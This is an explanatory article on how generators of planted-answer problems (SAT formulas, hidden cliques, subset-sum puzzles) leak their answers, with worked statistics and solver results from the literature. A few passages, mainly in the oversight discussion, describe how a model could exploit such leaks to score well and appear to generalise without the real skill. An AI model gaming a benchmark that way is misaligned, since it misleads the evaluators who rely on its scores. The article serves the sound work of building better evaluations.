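# How Problem Generators Give Away Their Planted Answers

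## What known-answer problems are and how they can leak

A known-answer problem family is a set of problems, usually of adjustable size, whose correct answers follow from how the problems are constructed. A generator is the program or random procedure that produces them. Many generators choose an answer first and then build a problem that has it as a solution. Computer scientists call this planting, and the built-in solution is the planted answer. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, trace the study of such generators to work by Sanchis in 1990 on producing hard test cases for solvers. Designers of AI benchmarks now plant answers too. But the construction can leave traces of the answer in the finished problem, and a solver that picks up these traces can score well without being able to solve problems of that kind in general.

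### Why build a problem backwards

In *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, Abram (2026) explains why AI systems that do research are hard to test. A system with web access may look up the answer to a problem with a published solution, but if nobody has solved the problem, the examiner has no answer to grade against. Abram proposes using a program to generate problems that are hard to solve, easy to check and adjustable in difficulty, and counts planted problems among the strongest defences against lookup. Adjustable difficulty also lets an examiner plot performance against problem size and see where a system starts to fail.

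Research on AI oversight also needs problems with known answers. When supervisors cannot check a model's work, they can still train it on easy problems with labels they trust and hope that the skill carries over to hard ones. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) lists this approach, easy-to-hard generalization, among the current proposals for supervising systems more capable than people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses the step from a training proxy to the true task, and calls the two tightly coupled when performance on the proxy reliably indicates performance on the true task. Testing whether a skill carried over requires hard problems with known answers, which planting supplies at any size. But a leak can spoil this test. If planting leaves the same trace in small and large problems, a model can learn to use that trace on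 the easy ones, keep using it on the hard ones, and appear to have generalised.

### Formulas and graphs

Much of the work on planting concerns two kinds of object, logical formulas and graphs. A formula has variables that can be true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, written x or ¬x. A clause joins literals with "or" (∨), so one true literal is enough to satisfy it. The formula joins its clauses with "and" (∧), so every clause has to hold. The satisfiability problem, SAT for short, asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true. Take

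(a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬c).

Setting a and b to true and c to false satisfies all three clauses. When every clause has exactly k literals, the problem is k-SAT.

Checking whether an assignment satisfies a formula takes one pass through the formula, but finding a satisfying assignment may take far longer, since 100 variables allow about 10³⁰ assignments. SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. It is also among the hardest problems in NP, because every other NP problem can be translated into it efficiently. Problems at least that hard are called NP-hard.

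A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges attached to it. The simplest random graph is made by tossing a coin for each pair of vertices and drawing an edge if it lands heads. With 1,000 vertices and a fair coin, the average degree is 499.5 and nearly all vertices lie within 50 of it, so a vertex with degree 600 would stand out.

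### Where the labels come from

The most direct way to label a random problem is to run an exact solver on it until the solver proves an answer. The generator plants no answer, so it can't leak one, but the proof can take too much computing time. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark in which language models write algorithms for large optimisation problems, takes its reference answers from the commercial solver Gurobi. A label is a certified optimum if Gurobi proves optimality within the time budget; otherwise it is only the best solution Gurobi found. The labels are therefore less reliable on harder problems, which are also the more interesting ones.

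Planting a solution while building a problem makes its answer known without a search. *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (2026) describes the common recipe for SAT: pick an assignment, draw clauses at random, and reject every clause that the assignment fails to satisfy. The resulting formula, however large, has at least one solution. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (2026) used planted formulas with three literals per clause to test solvers that an automated search had designed. At the largest size, three of the designs solved between 22% and 27% of 1,000 formulas. Since every formula had a solution, the rest were failures of the solvers, whereas an unsolved ordinary random formula might have had no solution. *Simulated Bifurcation Quantum Annealing* (2026) used planted problems from physics for a similar reason, because their best attainable energy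 is known at every size and nobody has to extrapolate from small cases.

Planting an answer also helps prevent badly posed questions. *ASP-Bench* (Szeider, 2026) contains plain-language puzzles for AI systems to translate into logic programs. For many of the hard ones, Szeider generated a feasible solution first and then wrote constraints around it.

The remaining route derives the problem from the answer by an operation that is easy to perform and hard to undo. It is planting in the broad sense, but a fixed calculation takes over much of the work that random choices do in the SAT recipe. Hen (2026), in *Planted-solution SAT and Ising benchmarks from integer factorization*, multiplies two primes p and q and writes the arithmetic of N = p × q as a SAT formula. Binary multiplication breaks down into simple operations on bits, each of which becomes a few clauses. The operation "c equals a and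 b", for instance, becomes

(¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c) ∧ (a ∨ ¬c) ∧ (b ∨ ¬c).

Fixing the output bits to the digits of N leaves a formula whose solutions are factorisations of N. For two d-bit primes, the number of clauses grows as d⁴. Hen ran two leading SAT solvers on these formulas, and the median time roughly doubled with each extra bit, reaching about 10,000 seconds at 27 bits. The clauses depend only on N and the lengths of the factors, so a leak would have to come from how someone picked the primes.

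Other derivations are simpler. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) builds school equations around a random answer and then disguises them, for example by adding a multiple of x to both sides. The answer to the linear equations is always a whole number from −12 to 12, so a solver that knew this could try all 25 candidates instead of doing algebra. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) makes decoding problems by choosing which 12 of 105 transmitted bits to corrupt and then computing the results of 52 parity checks. The solver has to work back from those results to the corrupted bits.

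*Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) calls it backward generation when a language model writes the problem text from a finished solution, and forward generation when the problem comes first. Text generated backward may not match its solution, so the procedure solves each new problem again and keeps it only if the answers agree.

A known answer isn't always the only one, or the best. In *ABD*, Batzoglou (2026) asks models for a rule that picks out the exceptions to a general law, and plants a reference rule in many of the problems. In two of the benchmark's three settings, 56.8% of the valid rules that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 proposed needed fewer exceptions than the planted one, though they were often very long formulas that failed on fresh data. Checking whether an answer works is therefore a better way to grade planted problems than comparing it with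 the planted answer, and both Batzoglou and Szeider grade this way.

Yehuda and colleagues proved that if an efficient generator produces correctly labeled "yes" and "no" cases of an NP-hard problem, sorting those cases is easier than solving the original problem, unless NP equals coNP, which few experts believe. Anyone who has the random bits used to generate a case can rerun the generator and confirm the label, so the bits serve as a short proof of either answer. Problems with short proofs for both answers form a class called NP ∩ coNP, which contains no NP-hard problem if NP and coNP differ. The generated task can still be hard. Factoring also has short proofs for both answers, and good solvers ran for hours on the largest of Hen's formulas. The theorem does not show where a given generator leaves a trace of the answer.

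### A leak in eight numbers

In a subset-sum puzzle the task is to find numbers in a list that add up to a target. Suppose a generator draws four planted numbers from 1 to 50 and four decoys from 51 to 100, uses the sum of the planted numbers as the target, and shuffles the list:

83, 12, 58, 44, 91, 7, 67, 31. Target: 94.

A solver without inside knowledge can try all 256 subsets, and each number added to the list doubles that count. But the answer is 7 + 12 + 31 + 44, the four smallest numbers. Size is a leak here, meaning a property of the generated problem that is easy to compute and carries information about the answer. "Take the four smallest" is a shortcut, a rule that gets answers from a leak and fails when the leak is removed. If the generator instead draws all eight numbers from 1 to 100 and plants four of them at random, the rule is right about once in 70 puzzles, no better than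 picking four numbers at random.

To judge whether a puzzle looks suspicious, we compare it with the null distribution, which consists of random problems of the same kind with nothing planted in them. For this puzzle, a null problem could be eight numbers from 1 to 100 and a target that is the sum of four more random numbers never added to the list. Null targets average 202, while the leaky generator's average 102. Only about 3% of null puzzles have a target of 94 or less, so a handful of leaky puzzles is enough to show that they don't come from the null distribution.

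Detection means telling that something was planted, and recovery means finding what was planted. In the example, one leak allows both. If the leak were weaker, with planted numbers drawn from 1 to 90 and decoys from 1 to 100, the average target would drop from 202 to 182. That drop would still be easy to detect over a batch of a hundred or so puzzles. Recovery would be harder, because the four smallest numbers in a single puzzle would seldom be the planted ones. Quiet planting keeps the problem statistically close to the null distribution, so that simple measurements help with neither task.

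Size is a first-order statistic because it involves one element at a time. The degree of a vertex and the number of times a literal occurs in a formula are also first-order. Second-order statistics involve pairs, such as how often two literals share a clause or how many neighbours two vertices have in common. A generator can hide the planted answer from first-order statistics but reveal it through second-order ones. Suppose it draws every number from 1 to 100 but tosses a coin to decide whether the four planted numbers are all even or all odd. Each planted number on its own is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100, just like a decoy. But two planted numbers always have the same parity, while a planted number and a decoy have the same parity only half the time.

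Some correlations between a simple feature and the answer are inherent regularities, which come from the problem itself rather than the generator, so they remain when the generator changes.

### A leak exists, a model can learn it, a model used it

Critics of a benchmark easily go from saying that its answers leak to saying that the model cheated, but the second claim requires a good deal more evidence.

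A leak is a property of the generator, so an investigator can look for one without testing an AI model. In the eight-number example, arithmetic is enough to check for one. In other cases, an investigator can compare planted problems with null ones or train a partial-input baseline. This is a simple predictor that sees only part of the problem, too little to solve it properly. If it does better than chance, the part it sees carries information about the answer.

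It takes a training experiment to find out whether a model can learn a leak, since a regularity may be too faint or too awkward for a learner to find. Recent evidence suggests that learners find a great deal. Koganti, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Programming*, gave a language-model agent 64 sample problems from each of 21 generators and had it write a solver for each generator, without showing it the generating rules or any solutions. The solvers averaged 0.971 on a scale where 1 is optimal and ran about 500 times faster than a fast conventional heuristic. On formulas where the goal is to satisfy as many clauses as possible, they used hidden logical rules that the problems shared and made limited local repairs instead of searching all assignments.

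Green and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale. Their coding agents wrote specialised solvers for 189 families of SAT formulas, and about 61% of the solvers built solutions or proofs directly from the structure of the problem. Both teams wanted speed on a known workload and were not studying cheating. Exploiting regularities was their goal, and Koganti and colleagues put the structure into their 21 generators on purpose. The same ability becomes a problem when a score is supposed to measure skill beyond the one generator.

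To show that a model actually used a leak, an experimenter has to change the problems and see how the model's performance changes. One option is a cross-generator test, in which the model is trained on problems from one generator and tested on the same task with problems from another. Another is to use matched pairs, two problems that are almost identical but have different answers.

The case study by Yehuda and colleagues shows the limits of such evidence. They trained a neural network to decide whether the results of one database query always lie within the results of another. A theorem prover labelled a small seed set, and rewriting rules that preserve the label produced 99 more examples from each seed. The network scored 94.2% on new problems made in the same way. Its accuracy was lower on the complete set of 537 million pairs of very short queries, where answering "no" every time would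 score above 90%. It was lower still on a balanced set of long queries. Yehuda and colleagues concluded that the network had exploited a property of the generation method. The conclusion is plausible, but they did not identify the property, and each drop in accuracy could have another cause. The short queries have a very different share of "yes" cases from the training data, and the long ones are at the top of the size range.

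One family in Green and colleagues' collection contained only one shuffled formula, with its variables renamed and its clauses reordered. The random split happened to put it in the test set, so the agent had never seen a shuffled formula from that family. Its solver scored 10,000 times worse than the conventional solver on the test set, but 14 times better once the experimenters removed the shuffled formula. Renaming and reordering don't change a formula's logic, so the solver must have relied on how the formulas were written.

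## Hidden cliques and vertex degrees

A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair shares an edge. Finding the largest clique in an arbitrary graph is NP-hard. To make a test graph with a known answer, a generator can start from a random graph on n vertices with edge probability 1/2, then pick k vertices at random and add every missing edge among them. The solver receives the finished graph and must find the k vertices. *Finding a Large Hidden Clique in a Random Graph* (Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov, 1998) credits this planted clique problem to Jerrum and Kučera, who posed it independently.

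A random graph on n vertices contains cliques even when none is planted, and the largest has about 2 log₂ n vertices when n is large. With n = 10,000, a typical random graph has some cliques of 21 vertices and none of 22, so a planted clique of 30 would be the largest.

### How far a clique raises degrees

Before planting, each of the k chosen vertices already has edges to about half of the other k − 1. Planting adds edges to the rest, so each chosen vertex's degree rises by about (k − 1)/2. Vertices outside the clique keep their original degrees, which vary like the number of heads in n − 1 coin tosses, with a standard deviation of about √n/2. The expected degree of a clique vertex is therefore about k/√n standard deviations above that of the other vertices.

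For n = 10,000, the average degree is 4,999.5 and the standard deviation is 50. The table shows the results when a solver guesses the k vertices with the highest degrees.

| Clique size k | Extra edges per clique vertex | Standard deviations | Correct vertices among the top k | Correct by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 249.5 | 5.0 | about 489 | 25 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 1.0 | 8 or 9 | 1 |
| 30 | 14.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

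At k = 500 the few wrong guesses are easy to remove, because a clique vertex has edges to nearly everything on the list, while an outsider has edges to only about half of it. At k = 100 the list contains more clique vertices than a random list would, but most of its entries are wrong, and at k = 30 it is useless. Sorting by degree requires no understanding of cliques, and neural networks trained on other graph tasks learn similar degree rules, as the section on graph connectivity describes.

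The largest clique is even easier to detect, because a solver can just count edges. Planting a clique of k vertices adds about k(k − 1)/4 edges, and the total has a standard deviation of about 3,500. The clique of 500 adds 62,000 edges, or 18 standard deviations. The clique of 100 adds only 0.7 standard deviations, and the clique of 30 adds 0.06.

To recover the whole clique by sorting, its lowest degree has to exceed the highest degree outside it. With more vertices, the luckiest outsider lies further above average, by a number of standard deviations that grows like √(log n). The clique therefore has to grow like √(n log n), and Kučera showed that a large enough multiple of this suffices. Dekel, Gurel-Gurevich and Peres (2010), in *Finding Hidden Cliques in Linear Time with High Probability*, give a short proof. They put a cut-off at n/2 + k/4, halfway between the two averages, and bound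 the chance that any vertex lands on the wrong side by

2(n + k) e^(−k²/8n).

For n = 10,000 and k = 500, the bound is far above 1, so it guarantees nothing. This is consistent with the table, which shows about eleven mistakes. At k = 1,100, the bound falls below 0.01.

### Using the edges between clique vertices

Alon and colleagues removed the logarithm by using more than the vertex degrees. Their method starts from the adjacency matrix, an n × n table with a 1 for each pair of vertices that shares an edge and a 0 for every other pair. An eigenvector of this table gives each vertex a score. For every vertex, the neighbours' scores add up to the vertex's own score times a fixed number, the eigenvalue.

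The largest eigenvalue is about n/2. Its eigenvector gives all vertices nearly the same score, so it barely distinguishes clique vertices from the rest. In a random graph with nothing planted, the remaining eigenvalues are at most about √n. A planted clique adds an eigenvalue of about k/2, whose eigenvector has high scores on the clique and small negative scores elsewhere. The eigenvalue is about k/2 because a clique vertex's neighbours in the clique contribute about k times its score, and its neighbours outside the clique subtract half of that.

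If k is at least 10√n, this eigenvalue is clearly the second largest. The algorithm takes the k vertices whose entries in its eigenvector are largest in absolute value. With high probability, at least five sixths of them belong to the clique. The algorithm then returns every vertex adjacent to at least 3k/4 of these k vertices, which keeps the whole clique and excludes every other vertex.

To handle a smaller multiple of √n, the algorithm guesses a few clique vertices and searches only their common neighbours. Two correct guesses leave about a quarter of the graph but almost the whole clique, so the ratio of clique size to the square root of the number of vertices roughly doubles in the remaining graph. The algorithm tries every set of guesses, so each extra vertex guessed multiplies the running time by up to n. For any fixed multiple of √n, the running time is still polynomial, meaning it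 grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

The constant 10 makes the proof work but is far above the practical limit. In *Revisiting the challenges of max-clique*, Marino and Kirkpatrick (2018) tested the eigenvector scores on graphs with 10,000 vertices. At k = 110, the top scores included about 90% of the clique, while sorting by degree would find about 11%. The share dropped to 25% at k = 100 and to 8%, about what sorting by degree gives, at k = 95.

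Later algorithms lowered the constant further. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, credit Deshpande and Montanari with reaching 0.61√n in time close to n². Their own algorithm counts small patterns of edges and non-edges, and reaches 0.332√n in about the time it takes to multiply two n × n matrices. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, lists a faster matrix multiplication method, which needs about n^2.25 steps, among the results OpenAI released in October 2026.

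### The conjecture about smaller cliques

All these methods need k to grow at least as fast as √n. Under one common form of the planted clique conjecture, for any fixed ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can detect or recover a planted clique of size k ≤ n^(1/2 − ε). Without a time limit, a solver can recover the clique by searching all sets of slightly more than 2 log₂ n vertices, but the number of such sets grows faster than any polynomial in n.

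The evidence consists of failed attempts and of proofs that whole families of algorithms fail. Kunisky and Mao list such proofs for a standard form of random local search, algorithms that use only averages over the data, a powerful hierarchy of optimisation methods called sum-of-squares, and low-degree polynomial tests, which the section on statistical tests explains. The sum-of-squares proofs do not quite cover every clique size below √n.

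AI systems settled many open questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, so older statements about the planted clique conjecture need checking. They refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which said that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), an October post on the blog Computational Complexity, lists lower bounds for finding cliques in arbitrary graphs among the results that depended on the hypothesis. The planted clique conjecture is a separate assumption about random graphs, and the evidence for it does not use the hypothesis.

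The planted clique conjecture was still in use in November 2026. In *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026) built a public-key encryption scheme whose security depends on a version of the conjecture and one other assumption. They know of no polynomial-time algorithm for cliques smaller than order √n. Nobody has proved the conjecture. A proof would show that P differs from NP, because if P equalled NP, a fast algorithm would find the largest clique in any graph. Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

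The conjecture describes what happens as n grows, so it does little to guarantee that the clique in a particular graph is hard to find. Marino and Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Hard Optimization Problems have Soft Edges*, used a simple greedy search on graphs with 10,000 vertices. From each starting vertex, it repeatedly added the candidate with the most edges to the other candidates. It stopped as soon as it had a clique too large to be there by chance, and then filled in the rest of the planted clique. This recovered planted cliques as small as 40 vertices. When the search started from every connected pair of vertices instead, it recovered cliques of 35 in all five graphs tested and cliques of 30 in two of five. At k = 30 the degrees are almost no help in finding the clique, but the problem is sometimes solvable because the graph is small enough to search.

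### Moving edges to keep degrees unchanged

A generator can remove the degree leak completely. Marino and Kirkpatrick describe a recipe that works one missing edge at a time:

1. Choose two clique vertices i and j that still lack an edge.
2. Find an outside neighbour u of i and an outside neighbour v of j, such that u and v are different and have no edge between them.
3. Remove the edges i–u and j–v, and add i–j and u–v.

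Each of the four vertices loses one edge and gains one, so planting does not change any vertex's degree or the total number of edges. Sorting by degree therefore does no better than chance.

The repair leaves the clique in place, along with most of the structure that the eigenvector method uses. The swaps remove about (k − 1)/2 outside edges from each clique vertex, but they spread this loss over the whole graph and leave the k clique vertices fully connected. The eigenvalue of about k/2 should therefore remain. The repair adjusts vertex degrees, a first-order statistic, while the eigenvector depends on how edges are arranged among groups of vertices.

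The repair's effect on difficulty depends on the size of the clique. In 2018 Marino and Kirkpatrick wrote that degree-matched graphs in a well-known benchmark collection appear harder to solve. In their 2022 experiments, the repair made no difference for cliques close to the natural size. The calculation predicts this, since such cliques barely raise degrees.

### The brock graphs overcorrect

The collection comes from a challenge for programs that find large cliques, run in 1992 and 1993 by DIMACS, a research centre at Rutgers University. Its 80 graphs include the "brock" family by Brockington and Culberson, who published their camouflage method in 1996. They wanted to defeat greedy programs that prefer vertices of high degree, so their generator lowers the degrees of the hidden clique's vertices.

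The graph brock800_1 has 800 vertices, edges between 65% of all pairs, and a hidden clique of 23 vertices. Simply adding the missing clique edges to a random graph would give each clique vertex about 22 × 0.35 ≈ 8 extra edges, raising its expected degree to 527, compared with an average of 519 in the whole graph. Drawing the edges between the clique and the rest of the graph with probability 0.64 instead of 0.65 would bring the expected degree back to 519.

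The actual figure is lower. In *Dynamic Local Search for the Maximum Clique Problem*, Pullan and Hoos (2011) measured an average degree of 515 in the clique they found and 519 over all vertices. One clique of 23 vertices is weak evidence, because the gap of 4 is less than two standard errors. But Pullan and Hoos attribute the low degrees to how the graph was built, and the purpose of the graph family supports this explanation.

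The comparison graph, C1000.9, is a random graph with 1,000 vertices, edge probability 0.9 and no planted clique. Its largest known cliques have 68 vertices, whose average degree is 906, compared with 900 for the whole graph. Planting a clique of that size would raise its members' degrees by nearly the same amount, an expected 67 × 0.1 = 6.7. Vertices in large cliques of random graphs therefore tend to have high degree even when nothing is planted. The brock generator pushes the degrees of its hidden clique's vertices below average, which misleads solvers that rely on this natural clue. The low degrees are also a trace of the generator, and a solver that knew about them could favour vertices of low degree.

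Pullan and Hoos's program, DLS-MC, has a setting called the penalty delay that controls how strongly it favours high-degree vertices. In each round, the program grows a clique by adding vertices and swaps vertices when it gets stuck. It then gives every vertex in the current clique a penalty point and starts the next round from a changed position, favouring vertices with few points. The penalty delay is the number of rounds before every penalised vertex loses a point. At a delay of 1, the points vanish at once, and high-degree vertices appear most often in the cliques the program builds. At a delay of 45, about 90% of the vertices in brock800_1 carry penalties, and a vertex's degree hardly affects how often it appears.

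Pullan and Hoos tried several delays on each graph and reported the best result. They also ran DAGS, an earlier program that favours vertices with many neighbours. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs in which each program reached the largest known clique.

| Graph | Largest known clique | Best penalty delay | DLS-MC | DAGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brock800_1 | 23 | 45 | 100 | 9 |
| brock800_2 | 24 | 45 | 100 | 20 |
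| brock800_3 | 25 | 45 | 100 | 19 |
| brock800_4 | 26 | 45 | 100 | 45 |
| C1000.9 | 68 | 1 | 100 | 5 |

DAGS did even worse on the random graph in the last row, where high degree is a good guide, than on the graphs in the first four rows. Some of the difference between the programs must therefore come from something other than their treatment of degrees, and the camouflage may not fully explain DAGS's results in the first four rows.

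DLS-MC exploits the generator in a weak sense. Its best delay depends on how the graph was made: 45 for all four brock800 graphs, 15 for the brock400 graphs and 1 for the random C graphs. Choosing the delay after seeing the results gives the solver information about the generator. Someone with an unfamiliar graph would first have to search for a good delay, and the reported running times leave out that search. But the delay does not reveal which vertices are in the clique. A delay of 45 makes the program select vertices almost regardless of degree, whereas a true shortcut would favour low degrees and fail on ordinary random graphs. Pullan and Hoos also found no sign that the program learns from the penalties which vertices belong to the clique. The comparison would be fairer if every graph used the same fixed delay or the same automatic rule for choosing it.

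Results for another program, QUALEX-MS, suggest that the camouflage hides less than it seems to. QUALEX-MS weights vertices using a mathematical relaxation of the whole problem. It found the hidden clique in all four brock800 graphs in about 12 seconds each, faster than DLS-MC on three of them. On C1000.9, it found a clique of only 64 vertices, while the best known has 68. One possible explanation is that the brock cliques can still be detected from the arrangement of edges after their degrees have been disguised, but Pullan and Hoos did not test this.

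### Planting an answer of natural size

*BHOSLIB*, a library of graphs with hidden optimum solutions, does not adjust vertex degrees. Its graphs come from Model RB, a method for generating random constraint problems. The generator makes n separate cliques of equal size, then repeatedly picks two cliques and adds a batch of random edges between them. The task is to find the largest independent set, a set of vertices with no edges between them. Such a set can contain at most one vertex from each clique, so it has at most n vertices. To hide a set of size n, the generator selects one vertex from each clique in advance and never adds an edge between two selected vertices. Exchanging edges and non-edges turns the result into a clique problem with the same answer.

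An ordinary planted clique has to be larger than any that arises by chance, and the extra size raises the degrees of its vertices. In Model RB, the hidden set is only as large as one that could occur in an unplanted graph generated the same way. The library's designer chose edge densities near the point where such sets stop occurring by chance, because problems there tend to be hardest.

Selected vertices still have slightly lower degrees. In the library's largest graph, with 100 cliques of 40 vertices, an average vertex has about 247 edges to other cliques. A selected vertex cannot be joined to one of the 40 vertices in each other clique, so it has about 1/40 fewer such edges, or 6. This is less than the ordinary spread between vertices. Any independent set of 100 vertices would show a similar deficit, planted or not, so most of the difference does not come from the planting.

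The designer released this graph in 2005 and conjectured that no ordinary PC would solve it within a day for at least 20 years. Solvers found sets of 96 vertices that year, 97 in 2007, 98 in 2010 and 99 in 2014, when the best program took 29 hours on average. A strong leak would probably have led a solver to the full 100. But these programs search for large sets in general, and none of the records came from a deliberate attempt to find a leak.

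### Choosing the graph or the hiding place

The degree leak can also occur when the original graph is not random. In *On Finding Randomly Planted Cliques in Arbitrary Graphs*, Agrimonti, Bressan and D'Orsi (2025) studied a model in which the generator takes any graph and plants a clique on a fixed fraction of its vertices, chosen at random. If no vertex in the original graph has edges to nearly all the others, a fast algorithm based on degrees finds a clique that covers a smaller fixed fraction of the vertices.

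When the clique is not placed at random, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a clique containing a fixed fraction of the vertices, however small, even if the graph has one containing almost half of them. This result assumes the Unique Games Conjecture and P ≠ NP. Fortnow lists a proof of the conjecture among OpenAI's October 2026 results, which leaves only P ≠ NP as an assumption. Agrimonti and colleagues also constructed graphs, with some vertices of very high degree, in which sorting by degree reveals almost nothing about a randomly planted clique.

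In *How to hide a clique?*, Feige and Grinberg (2020) let an adversary with unlimited computing power inspect a random graph before choosing where to plant the clique. The adversary could, for instance, pick vertices of low degree so that sorting vertices by degree would not reveal the clique. Feige and Grinberg adapted an optimisation method for ordinary planted cliques and proved that, with edge probability 1/2 and a clique of order √n, it almost surely finds the largest clique wherever the adversary plants.

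In sparser graphs, the choice of which vertices to plant on can matter a great deal. In a graph with n = 10,000 vertices and edge probability 1/√n = 0.01, an independent set of 5,000 vertices can be planted by deleting the edges among them. If those vertices are chosen at random, they have about 50 edges each and the others about 100. This gap is roughly five standard deviations, so sorting by degree almost solves the problem. Feige and Grinberg proved that if an adversary chooses the vertices, no polynomial-time algorithm reliably finds an independent set of that size as n grows, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. Their adversary may need far more computing time than any real generator has, so the proof does not give a practical way to make hard graphs.

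## Planted satisfiability formulas and clause patterns

The common way to plant a solution in a formula, called naive planting, is to reject every random clause that the hidden assignment violates. This biases the remaining clauses.

A literal agrees with the hidden assignment if the assignment makes it true. A clause with three literals has eight possible patterns of agreement, and all eight are equally common in a random formula. The naive generator never produces the pattern in which all three literals disagree. The other seven patterns contain 21 literals, and 12 of them agree. A literal in a planted 3-SAT formula therefore agrees with the hidden assignment with probability 4/7, or about 57%, compared with 50% in a random formula.

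### Taking a majority vote

The shortcut sets each variable to true if it appears more often without a negation than with one, and to false otherwise. Its accuracy depends on the density d, the number of clauses per variable.

A variable appears about 3d times. Each appearance counts as +1 if the literal agrees with the hidden assignment and −1 if it disagrees. These values average 4/7 − 3/7 = 1/7, so the expected total is 3d/7. The number of appearances varies randomly between variables, which makes the standard deviation of the total about √(3d). The vote is right when the total is positive, and the expected total is √(3d)/7 standard deviations above zero.

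At d = 5.5, this is 0.58 standard deviations, and by the normal approximation the vote gets about 72% of the variables right. At d = 20, it is 1.11 standard deviations, and the vote gets about 87% right. With 10,000 variables, the density has to reach about 226 before the vote makes only one mistake on average.

Detection needs far fewer clauses. At d = 5.5, the squared difference between a variable's numbers of plain and negated appearances averages 16.5 in a random formula and 22.1 in a naively planted one. In a formula with 1,000 variables, that gap is more than seven standard errors.

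Test makers care about densities near 4.27 because random 3-SAT formulas are hardest to solve there and almost certainly unsatisfiable above it. Many good solvers are incomplete, meaning they can find a solution but cannot prove that none exists. Testing them near or above 4.27 requires formulas known to have a solution, and nobody can get large ones by generating random formulas and filtering out the unsatisfiable ones.

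### Hiding an assignment and its opposite

*Hiding Satisfying Assignments* (Achlioptas, Jia and Moore, 2004) proposed hiding two solutions, an assignment and its complement, which gives every variable the opposite value. The generator rejects a clause if either assignment violates it. This removes the pattern in which all three literals agree with the original assignment, as well as the one in which none do. The six remaining patterns contain 18 literals, 9 of which agree, so a majority vote is no better than guessing.

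They compared these formulas with naively planted ones and with random formulas. Two of their solvers, zChaff and Satz, are complete, meaning that they can eventually prove that no solution exists. Both set variables one at a time and back up after a contradiction. At densities from 20 to 60, zChaff needed between 100 and 100,000 times fewer branching decisions on naively planted formulas than on random ones. With a complementary pair, almost all of this advantage disappeared.

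Satz found all three kinds about equally hard. It always tries "false" first, so it doesn't use literal counts when choosing a value, whereas zChaff's branching rule favours the majority. This contrast is good evidence that zChaff benefited from the leak. However, Satz differs from zChaff in other ways too, and Achlioptas and colleagues predicted but did not test that a majority rule would make Satz behave like zChaff. They also analysed a simpler heuristic that satisfies random literals and then any clauses that have become forced. It works up to density 2.667 on random formulas and on those with a complementary pair, and only up to 2.679 on naive ones, so a solver that ignores the counts gains almost nothing from the planting.

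WalkSAT, an incomplete solver, starts from a random assignment and flips one variable at a time, sometimes at random and sometimes to reduce the number of violated clauses. On formulas with 10,000 variables and densities below the threshold, it needed as many flips for formulas with a hidden complementary pair of solutions as for random formulas. Near density 4.2, it could not solve either kind in 100 million flips. But when the experimenters started WalkSAT from an assignment that matched one of the hidden solutions on 75% of the variables, it solved the complementary-pair formulas about as easily as naive ones. The biases toward the two solutions cancel only when an assignment matches each solution on half the variables.

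### Reweighting the clauses

In *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*, Jia, Moore and Strain (2005) returned to a single hidden assignment and changed how often each kind of clause appears. A clause with t literals that agree with the assignment gets a weight of qᵗ, except that clauses with t = 0 are still forbidden. Setting q = 1 gives the naive generator. A smaller q makes clauses with many agreeing literals rarer.

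To find the q that balances the literals, fix one literal in a clause and add up the weights of all patterns for the other two. These sum to (1 + q)². If the fixed literal agrees, the total weight is q(1 + q)². If it disagrees, the total is (1 + q)² − 1, because the pattern in which all three disagree is missing. The two are equal when

(1 − q)(1 + q)² = 1, which simplifies to q² + q − 1 = 0.

The positive solution is q* = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618. At this value, literals that agree with the hidden assignment are as common as literals that disagree with it. Below q*, most literals disagree, and Jia and colleagues call such formulas deceptive.

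The effect on a local search such as WalkSAT can be seen in the number of violated clauses. The table gives the expected number for formulas with 10,000 variables and 55,000 clauses when the current assignment matches the hidden one on 45%, 50% or 55% of the variables.

| Formula | 45% | 50% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (q = 1) | 7,141 | 6,875 | 6,550 |
| Balanced (q = 0.618) | 6,828 | 6,875 | 6,824 |
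| Deceptive (q = 0.3) | 6,501 | 6,875 | 7,124 |

A random starting assignment agrees with the hidden solution on about 50% of the variables. From there, reducing the number of violated clauses leads toward the hidden solution on naive formulas and away from it on deceptive ones. On balanced formulas, the number falls slightly in both directions, so it gives almost no guidance at the start.

Jia and colleagues tested zChaff, WalkSAT and Survey Propagation, which passes numerical messages between clauses and variables to estimate the variables' values. For zChaff, balanced formulas with 200 variables were about as hard as random ones and much harder than naive ones. The table combines their results for the two incomplete solvers, WalkSAT and Survey Propagation, with the earlier results for complementary pairs.

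| Formula | Literals that agree | Survey Propagation succeeds up to density | Growth of WalkSAT's time at density 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 4.25 | no solution to find |
| Naive | 57% | 5.6 | polynomial |
| Complementary pair | 50% | 4.8 | polynomial |
| Balanced | 50% | 4.25 | exponential |
| Deceptive (q = 0.3) | 42% | somewhat above 4.25 | exponential and steeper |

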